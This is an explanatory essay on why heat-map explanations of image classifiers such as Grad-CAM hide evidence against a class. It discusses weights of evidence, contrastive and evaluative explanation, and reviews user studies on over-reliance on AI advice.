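Suppose the signed map for a picture of a husky on grass has contributions of +6 from the head, +2 from the collar and 0 from the grass. Snow would have lowered the score by 5, but there is none in the picture, so the map doesn't show this effect. A network that ignored snow could produce the same map. Restoring the negative values that Grad-CAM removes wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because this map has none.

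The same applies to a contrastive map of this picture. It can show which visible regions favoured "husky" over "wolf", but not that snow would have changed the result. To find that out, a user needs at least one other image, either a real one with snow or an edited version of the original.

Handwritten digits are a partial exception. Ancona and colleagues explained a network's score for a zero and found that Integrated Gradients gave high values to the empty space in the middle, where other digits often have a stroke, while a method that removed one pixel at a time did not. They then removed pixels in the order given by each map. At first, removing the pixels ranked highest by the one-at-a-time method changed the score more, but after about 20 removals the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. The empty pixels seem to have mattered together, though each had little effect alone.

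The map could show this absence because a missing stroke leaves black pixels in a predictable place, and black differed from the baseline. A missing object leaves no such blank space in a photograph. The area where snow might have been contains grass, which has its own effect on the score, and black pixels may belong to a dog's fur.

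## How evidence for and against should be combined

Even when every sign in a heat map is correct, a user judging whether "husky" is the right answer still needs to know what in the picture favours it, what favours another answer, and which side is stronger. Statisticians have a measure for this, called the weight of evidence.

### Weight of evidence

Suppose a doctor is deciding between flu and a cold. A fever favours flu to the extent that it is more common with flu than with a cold. For an observation e, a hypothesis h and a rival hypothesis h′, the weight of evidence is

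W = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

where P(e | h) is the probability of the observation if h is true. A positive weight favours h, a negative weight favours h′, and zero favours neither. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878). The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, called the topic almost as important as probability itself.

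Bayes' rule, which describes how new information should change probabilities, then becomes a simple addition:

log [ P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) ] = log [ P(h) / P(h′) ] + W

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of h against h′ after the observation, and the first term on the right is the logarithm of those odds before the observation. Each further observation adds its own weight. The logarithms in this table have base 2, so a weight of +1 doubles the odds and −1 halves them.

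| Observation | Probability with flu | Probability with a cold | Factor in favour of flu | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | +3 |
| Muscle aches | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | +1 |
| Negative flu test | 0.03 | 0.96 | 1/32 | −5 |
| Total | | | 1/2 | −1 |

If flu and a cold were equally likely at the start, the odds of flu are now 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. Without the negative test, the weights would add up to +4, the odds would be 16 to 1, and the probability of flu would appear to be 94%.

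Knowing that the list leaves out evidence against flu wouldn't help the doctor much, because the correction depends on how strong that evidence is, and the doctor can't tell that from the fever and muscle aches. If the missing observation favoured a cold by a factor of only 2, the correct probability of flu would be 89%. If the factor were 1,024, it would be 1.5%.

The probability of flu also depends on the starting odds. If colds were 16 times as common as flu, the probability of flu would be 3% with all three observations and 50% with only the first two. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues keep the starting odds separate from the evidence because even experts tend to neglect the starting odds. They criticise other explanation methods for explaining only the final probability, which combines the odds with the evidence.

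Addition works even when observations overlap, as long as each weight takes the earlier observations into account. Suppose fever and chills always occurred together. Whichever symptom the doctor counted first would get +3, and the other would add nothing. The total would be the same either way, but the individual weights would depend on the order. Neighbouring regions of a photograph often show parts of the same object, so their weights would also depend on the order.

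### Why heat-map values are not weights of evidence

A weight of evidence compares two hypotheses, but an attribution usually concerns a single class score. The two measures can look completely different even in a very simple classifier.

A naive Bayes classifier treats all observations as independent and gives each class the score

S(h) = log P(h) + Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | h)

If each term of the sum is the attribution of one observation, the fever contributes log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 to "flu" and log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 to "cold". The logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative, so a map with negative values clipped would be blank for either diagnosis, although the fever and the muscle aches both favour flu. Subtracting the cold's value from the flu's gives +3, the correct weight of evidence for the fever.

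In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used a classifier of this type to get the probabilities for the formula. An ordinary image classifier computes class scores directly from the pixels, without estimating how probable a patch of snow is in a picture of a husky.

Contrastive maps come closer to weights of evidence, because under softmax the difference between two class scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between the classes. The snow's −6 in the husky example therefore works much like a weight of evidence, but only because the example's numbers add up exactly. Grad-CAM values don't add up exactly in most networks, and contributions also depend on the choice of baseline. The scores may also reflect how common each class was in the training data, so they can mix starting odds with evidence.

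The diagnosis example therefore shows that clipping the evidence against a class makes the case for it look stronger than it is, but not by how much. With a map of only one class, even the direction of the error is certain only for that class's score, because the hidden evidence may have lowered the rival's score just as much.

### "Why this?" and "rather than what?"

Weights of evidence compare a hypothesis with a rival, and many philosophers think why-questions do the same. Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. However, every event has many causes, and most would not satisfy the person asking. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened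 in India rather than in other countries.

Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Lipton argues that a good explanation cites a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, a drought in India can't explain why India had a famine when another country that also had a drought did not.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation, mainly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they don't mention a foil. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, the head in the husky example is a poor answer to why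 the image was classified as "husky" rather than "wolf", because it raised both scores by the same amount.

Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Miller notes that mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". A complete explanation of the label "beetle" would have to cover the eyes, wings and everything else the program checked.

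Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no foil because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity. An engineer who looks through heat maps to learn what a network responds to may have no rival class in mind.

Philosophers also dispute whether contrastive or non-contrastive explanation is more basic. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, discusses several who think that explaining "P rather than Q" always includes explaining P. Lipton's counterexample is that a preference for contemporary plays may explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. Gijsbers concludes that the two sides can agree, because a contrastive explanation is one part of a full explanation, which would cover every alternative. Nobody can give a full explanation of a real event. For a classifier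 with a fixed list of classes, the signed maps of all the classes do contain every contrast between them, but with a thousand classes, few users would look at every map.

A more practical difficulty is that the foil often has to be guessed. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, showed 200 people short stories about everyday actions, such as a woman opening a window in a hot room. One group chose which foil the person asking "why?" had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils (0.82), followed by judgements of closeness (0.62) and of what could happen next (0.58).

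The stories were not about image classifiers, and participants had only three foils to choose from. Still, the result is a reason to let users pick the rival class themselves, since a program that always compares the winner with the runner-up will sometimes make a comparison the user didn't want.

Lipton also leaves open what an explanation should include when several differences between fact and foil work against each other, as they usually do in a classifier. "The snow" is a correct answer to "Why wolf rather than husky?", but a user who hears only about the snow won't know that the collar almost cancelled it out. Users need the evidence on both sides to judge how close the outcome was, even though one cause may be enough to explain it.

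### Evaluative AI

Even a contrastive explanation can be one-sided. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an opinion and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, current explanation tools resemble Bluster. If they recommend A, they explain why A is right and why B is wrong, but leave out the evidence for B. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names alone could explain that result.

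Miller proposes tools that work like Prudence and calls the approach evaluative AI. Such a tool doesn't have to recommend anything. It can narrow the options to the plausible ones, and the user chooses which to examine. The tool presents evidence for and against each option, however likely it rates that option.

Miller's prototype for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible conditions and highlights three. If the user selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The prototype leaves the decision to the doctor.

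The main argument for this design is that people tend to fixate on one answer and stop looking for reasons against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that a display without negative evidence omits the evidence good decision makers look for.

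Le and colleagues used weights of evidence to build a tool that shows evidence for and against, and people who used it made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation. They also suggest letting experts adjust the importance of each piece of evidence. For example, a clinician who sees that thick hair on the skin has a large weight could set its importance to zero. The clinician can do this only if the display includes the hair, whether it counts for or against the diagnosis.

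Presenting evidence for and against every class is impractical when there are hundreds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead rule out groups of classes in steps. A medical system could first present the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, then the evidence for one virus over the others.

The simplest way to apply Miller's proposal to heat maps would be to show a signed map for each likely class. A map of weighted contrast for each class would be safer, because the signs in a signed map can change while the predictions stay the same. The weighted contrast map compares the class with all the others, much as Le and colleagues compare each hypothesis with its alternatives.

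Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI demands more mental effort than a recommendation and that users may ignore the evidence, just as they ignore other explanations. Miller intends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about. A recommendation may be more useful when little is at stake or time is short.

### What different displays let a user infer

The table compares four displays of the husky example, assuming that the values are exact, that both classes use the same scale, and that the user can read the numbers.

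| Display | Head, collar, snow | What the user can infer | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped map for "husky" | 6, 2, 0 | The head and collar raised the husky score. | Whether anything lowered it |
| Signed map for "husky" | 6, 2, −5 | The snow lowered the husky score to 3. | How each region affected "wolf" |
| Clipped maps for both classes | 6, 2, 0 and 6, 0, 1 | The collar favoured "husky" and the snow favoured "wolf". | How strongly, and which class scored higher |
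| Signed contrastive map | 0, 5, −6 | The snow outweighed the collar, so "wolf" scored higher by 1. | Whether the head affected either score |

Clipping never reverses the order of two numbers, so wherever the two clipped maps differ, the region favoured the class with the higher value. But clipping can shrink the difference, which is why the two maps together make "husky" look like the winner. A region that lowered both scores by different amounts would be dark in both maps, which would hide its effect on the choice.

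A pair of signed maps contains everything in the table, but the user has to subtract one map from the other. In an earlier survey, Miller similarly argues that two complete text explanations don't take advantage of a contrastive question, because the person still has to find the difference between them. Subtracting colours by eye across two photographs is probably even harder.

Printing the class scores beside a clipped map would restore some of the missing information. If the clipped husky map came with the husky score of 3, the user could see that the visible contributions add up to 8, so something must have lowered the score by 5. Adding the wolf score of 4 would show that wolf won by 1. The user still couldn't trace the difference to the snow, but would have reason not to treat the clipped map as all the evidence.

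### The case for leaving evidence out

Miller's survey found that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes and that complete explanations are too much to take in. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues likewise recommend including only the most relevant facts. A map with two colours and many faint patches is harder to read than one that highlights a single region. A user who only wants to check that the network used the animal instead of the background may not need the negative values.

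This is a good argument for leaving out weak evidence, but clipping leaves out negative evidence however strong it is. In the diagnosis example, a doctor who kept only the two weights largest in size, +3 and −5, would get a probability of 20%. That is much closer to the correct 33% than the 94% from keeping only the positive weights. A simpler heat map could likewise hide values close to zero and keep strong ones of either sign.

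Designers may also want an explanation to build trust. Miller points out in his survey that someone with this aim may prefer a convincing explanation to an accurate one. Clipped maps suit this aim well, but the aim conflicts with the interests of a user trying to find out whether the prediction is wrong.

Another objection is that weights of evidence are the wrong kind of explanation. According to Miller's survey, people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues defend the measure by citing research in which people's stated confidence was proportional to the logarithm of the odds. The two claims don't really conflict. A cause may be the best explanation for someone who wants to understand a prediction, but someone deciding whether to believe the prediction needs some idea of how strong the evidence is.

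Two-colour maps can also mislead. Many Grad-CAM pictures use a rainbow scale on which blue means a value near zero, so a user familiar with them could take a blue patch in a signed map for an unimportant one. The meaning of blue also depends on the question. In a signed husky map it marks features that lowered the husky score, while in a contrastive map it marks features that favoured "wolf", even if they raised both scores. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* warns that users may misinterpret any map that doesn't state its comparison. For example, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network saw a dog rather than a cat. A caption such as "red favours husky, blue favours wolf" would remove much of this ambiguity.

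A caption can't help if the negative regions contain little evidence about the choice, as in the ordinary Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs. Colouring those regions bright blue would make them look more informative than they are. So for close rivals, a contrastive map would be better than an ordinary map with the ReLU turned off.

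## Experiments with people

Researchers could test how clipping affects users by showing one group signed heat maps and another group the same maps with the negative values set to zero, then comparing the groups' decisions. We found no such experiment with images, though our search was limited. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments with highlighted text and from image experiments that varied something other than whether negative values were shown.

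### Highlighting words for and against an answer

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reports the experiment closest to a comparison of clipped and signed maps. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with help from an AI system that was right 84% of the time. All the assisted groups saw the system's answer and its confidence. One group also saw highlights on the words that most favoured that answer. Another saw those highlights and, in a second colour, the words that favoured the opposite answer. With only two possible answers, a word that favours "negative" counts against "positive", so the first display corresponds closely to a clipped map and the second to a signed one.

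About 100 people worked under each condition, each labelling 50 reviews. Accuracy did not differ significantly between one-sided and two-sided highlights for either type of review. For beer reviews, people got 82% right without help, 89% with the answer and confidence alone, and 88% when they also saw one-sided highlights. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. If results varied as much under two-sided highlights as under one-sided ones, the margin of error for the difference between the two was about 1.7 percentage points.

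The type of highlighting did affect how often people agreed with the system. In a pilot study, highlights made people more likely to follow wrong advice, but less so when they marked words for both answers. In the main study, another group saw two-sided highlights only when the system's confidence was below about 89%, the range where it made seven of its eight mistakes. On these reviews, they agreed with the system less often than people with one-sided highlights did, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that doubting the system wasn't enough, because people still had to find the right answer themselves.

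In one example, the system wrongly classified a book review as positive, with 63% confidence. The display highlighted the review's most positive and most negative sentences. Without the negative highlight, a reader could easily have stopped at the positive sentence and missed how the review ended.

The experiment may understate the harm that clipping does to users of heat maps. Everyone who saw highlights also saw the system's confidence, which already showed how close the decision was. Readers can also recognise a complaint about a beer without any highlighting, but nobody can tell by looking at a patch of snow whether it lowered a network's score for "husky".

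The study also used four-choice questions from a law school admission test. One group read an argument for the system's answer, and another read arguments for its two most likely answers. Accuracy again did not differ significantly between the groups. The second group saw more answers explained, but not necessarily what was wrong with the system's choice, since an argument for a rival answer may not address that.

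*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes a purer test of the effect of showing an attribution's sign, but it does not test clipping. After a short tutorial, online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A simple linear classifier picked the ten words with the largest weights in each review, whether positive or negative. One group of 80 saw these words in shades of blue, which corresponds to a heat map of absolute values. Another group of 80 saw them in green if they pointed to a genuine review and in red if they pointed to a fake.

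People got about 60% of the reviews right without help. The blue highlights did not improve this significantly. The red and green highlights raised it to about 70%, significantly more than the blue ones did.

However, neither group saw the classifier's prediction, and the colours partly revealed it, because a review full of red words was probably one the classifier had labelled fake. Adding the predicted label to the coloured highlights brought no further significant improvement, as one would expect if people had already inferred the label from the colours. Someone looking at a heat map usually knows the predicted class, so they would learn less from the colours.

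The same paper includes a comparison of signed and unsigned highlights for BERT, a language model. People again did better with the signed ones, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods also highlighted different words.

The results of the two studies are compatible. The sign helped people who didn't know the system's answer, but had no clear effect on the accuracy of people who knew both its answer and its confidence. It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to images. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* warns that interpreting images may differ from understanding text, which depends more on culture and life experience.

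### What people can tell from a heat map

The Grad-CAM paper reports two experiments with online workers. In the first, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs containing objects from exactly two categories and made a map for each category. They asked 43 workers which of the two a map depicted, and collected nine answers for each map.

The workers named the right category 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. With guided backpropagation alone, they were right 44.44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the finding that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, a method similar to guided backpropagation, raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%.

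None of these maps showed evidence against a class. The experiment varied whether the map depended on the class, and people did better when it did. But even with class-dependent maps, the workers were wrong almost 40% of the time, although the two categories were usually quite different objects. Similar categories such as "husky" and "wolf" would probably be harder.

In the second experiment, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and rated which network seemed more reliable. A score of 2 meant that VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable, 1 slightly more reliable, and 0 equally reliable. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

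Again, neither method showed evidence against the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, which made the comparison fair but left out the cases where a user most needs a warning. The workers recognised the better network even from guided backpropagation maps, which hardly depend on the class, so they may have judged the networks partly by how clearly the maps outlined the object. Neither experiment used the paper's counterfactual maps, which show what the ReLU removes.

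People sometimes learn almost nothing from a saliency map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at maps for pictures with captions and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study did not compare signed and unsigned maps, but it shows that users can miss information even when the map contains the relevant numbers. Signed maps might therefore not make users aware of the evidence against a class.

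Highlights change what people pay attention to. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked participants which features mattered for a network's classifications. Participants who saw saliency maps more often mentioned highlighted features such as legs, tails and bellies, while those who didn't more often mentioned general properties such as the background and colour. Showing the class scores did not change how often participants mentioned the highlighted features.

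Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that saliency maps might lead people to neglect important features that aren't highlighted. Clipping could plausibly cause harm in this way. In the husky example, a clipped map would draw attention to the head and collar, and a user might then give less thought to the snow than someone with no map. The experiment compared showing maps with showing none, though, so it can't show whether colouring the negative regions would prevent this. The result for class scores suggests that printing them beside a clipped map might not make users look for what is missing.

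*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports an experiment on signed explanations of images, with 43 participants and 150 images from different ImageNet classes. The method divides an image into shapes and calculates each shape's positive or negative contribution to the class score. In one task, participants saw an image masked according to an explanation and guessed the class. In the other, they saw several explanations side by side and chose the easiest to interpret. Of the other methods in the table, SHAP-BPT and PartitionSHAP also assign signed contributions, but to regions instead of shapes.

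| Method | Correct guesses | Chosen as easiest to interpret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | – |

Participants strongly preferred MorphoSHAP to Grad-CAM, although they guessed slightly better with Grad-CAM. We can't attribute the preference to the sign of the contributions, because the methods also differ in how they calculate contributions and in the units they highlight. People may have liked the clear outlines. The guessing task wouldn't reveal much about negative evidence either, since the parts of an image that best identify its class are mostly those that support it.

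*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, gives another reason to doubt such tasks. It found that the choice of method mattered most when participants saw only the parts of an image that the method had marked as relevant. People rarely use saliency maps this way outside a laboratory. They normally see the whole image, and in experiments that showed the whole image, even heavily distorted maps usually did not make people perform worse.

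### Whether heat maps help people notice wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants said whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were correct for 70% of the images. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a short text, and 20 with both.

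Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the system was wrong, however, participants' accuracy with only a text was 6.2 percentage points lower than with only a map, and 7.3 points lower than with both. The texts seem to have persuaded people to accept wrong suggestions.

Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Good explanations of correct suggestions helped participants, as did poor explanations of wrong ones. In one X-ray, for instance, the system wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. In cases like these, participants who saw both a map and a text were 6.3 points more accurate than those without an explanation, and 4.5 points more accurate than those with only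 a map.

When the system gave a good explanation for a wrong suggestion, or a poor explanation for a correct one, participants' accuracy with saliency maps fell by 4.9 points, and they would have been better off with no explanation. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and convincing explanations led participants to agree.

This is relevant to clipping because a wrong finding may have real support in one part of the X-ray and strong evidence against it in another, and a clipped map would highlight only the support. But the study varied the format of the explanation, not whether it included negative attributions, and all its maps came from Grad-CAM. It therefore doesn't show whether blue areas would have helped participants reject wrong suggestions or led them to reject correct ones too.

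The participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. On average, they ranked text first and saliency maps last, below having no explanation. They also thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. The large preference for MorphoSHAP is therefore weak evidence that it would improve decisions.

In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), highlighting a supporting feature made some mistakes look less serious. In one case, a network labelled a picture "lemon" although the official label was "pot pie". The network's explanation was another picture of a lemon, which some participants saw with the pulp highlighted. For a group of such items, participants gave an average correctness rating of 1.93 with highlighting and 1.77 without it.

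The difference was small, appeared only for certain items, and did not necessarily reflect a misunderstanding. If a picture contains both a lemon and a pie, "lemon" is a more reasonable answer than the official label implies, and the highlight helps people see why. The experiment varied the amount of supporting information but did not include a display that also marked the features supporting "pot pie", which might have led people to weigh the two answers more evenly.

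Better maps don't necessarily lead to better decisions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* cites an experiment in which people relied too much on the AI system when the saliency maps were better. In another, on visual quality control, highlights in the wrong place made people perform worse than they did with no explanation. Signed maps could cause the same problem. If a method gives a region the wrong sign, or marks regions that have little to do with the choice, colouring them blue adds misplaced highlights that a clipped map would not have.

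People may also react to the mere presence of an explanation, so Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included a "placebo explanation" in a large experiment, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They found that feature attributions helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

### Showing evidence for several answers

Two experiments tested explanations that cover more than one answer. Neither used images, but they come closer than most to Miller's evaluative AI.

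Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Every participant saw six features of each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. They also saw each feature's weight of evidence for or against a price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about that price. Another saw the same evidence but not the recommendation. The third group didn't see a recommendation either, but could look at the evidence about all three prices.

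In the table, over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that participants also gave, and under-reliance is the share of its correct answers that they did not give. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a participant's confidence in an answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Display | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
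| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and evidence about it | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence about one price, recommendation hidden | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all prices, recommendation hidden | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the recommendation accounted for the whole fall in over-reliance. Adding the evidence about the other prices didn't significantly change over-reliance, but it greatly reduced under-reliance and improved the Brier score. People apparently found it hard to use evidence about a single price when they didn't know which price it was about or what the alternatives looked like.

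The experiment did not test the effect of removing negative evidence, because all three groups saw evidence both for and against. The groups differed in the number of prices explained and in whether they saw a recommendation. Over-reliance was highest in the group that saw signed evidence beside a recommendation, which is how most people would see a signed heat map. Negative values alone therefore do not guarantee that users will question a wrong prediction.

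The benefit of seeing all the evidence was also modest. Someone who gave every chosen answer a confidence of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, better than any group's average. The task was unusually difficult because the researchers chose a set of houses on which the model was wrong half the time. This also made avoiding over-reliance more valuable than it would be with a more accurate model.

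In a separate experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained their decisions in writing. Those who saw the evidence about all three prices used it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

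Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, studied which alternative an explanation should compare with an AI's recommendation. Their 628 participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences. An AI system recommended the right exercise about 71% of the time. One-sided explanations listed all the reasons for its choice. Contrastive explanations compared the recommendation with another exercise and mentioned only the differences, including any advantages of the other exercise. According to one, resistance training might build more muscle than pilates, but pilates was better for flexibility.

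The rival exercise was the one most people would probably choose, a random one, or the one the participant had already picked. To measure learning, Buçinca and colleagues gave participants five tasks without help before the main part of the experiment and five more afterwards. The learning scores in the table are the share of correct answers on the later tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the earlier ones.

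| Explanation | Learning score | Over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 32% | – |
| One-sided | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely human choice than from one-sided explanations. They also learned more than from contrasts with a random alternative, but that difference was only marginally significant. While they had help, people were right 56% of the time with the contrast to a likely human choice and 58% with one-sided explanations, not a significant difference. None of the contrastive explanations significantly reduced over-reliance.

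The design of the experiment may explain why. Whenever the system's recommendation was wrong, the experiment compared it with a likely human choice that was also wrong, and usually worse, which made the system's mistake look good. A contrastive heat map could have the same effect. If the picture shows a malamute, a map of "husky" against "wolf" might show good reasons for preferring "husky", but it would not direct the user to the right breed.

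This experiment varied both the rival and the content of the explanation, and the contrastive explanations were also shorter. It suggests that heat maps might teach users more if the rival were the class they had in mind instead of the network's runner-up. That is an extrapolation, because the explanations were full sentences about exercise, and participants could remember facts from them, whereas a coloured patch on a photograph doesn't explain why a feature matters.

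Buçinca and colleagues also cite a more encouraging fact-checking study, in which a language model gave people reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false. This reduced their over-reliance on the model's wrong answers. Unlike in the exercise experiment, one of the two sets of reasons always supported the correct answer. A signed map for a two-class network with a single output has the same advantage. With a thousand classes, evidence against "husky" may give a user reason to doubt the answer without suggesting a better one.

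### What a direct test would require

A direct test would show two groups the same predictions, explained with the same method and colour scale, and change only whether negative values appear. It would need many wrong predictions, which the Grad-CAM study of reliability left out. It would also have to measure under-reliance, because blue patches might make people doubt correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Running the test with and without class scores would show whether the scores make up for the missing evidence, as confidence figures may have done in the review experiment.

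A third group could see blue patches in random places, as a placebo. If this group also rejected more wrong predictions, the benefit would come from general caution rather than the information in the negative values. For close rivals, the experiment should use contrastive maps. With ordinary maps, it might show no benefit simply because their signs weren't informative.

Such an experiment would also have to be fairly large. In the house-price study, over-reliance varied between people with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With the same variation, researchers would need about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 300 per group for a 5-point difference.
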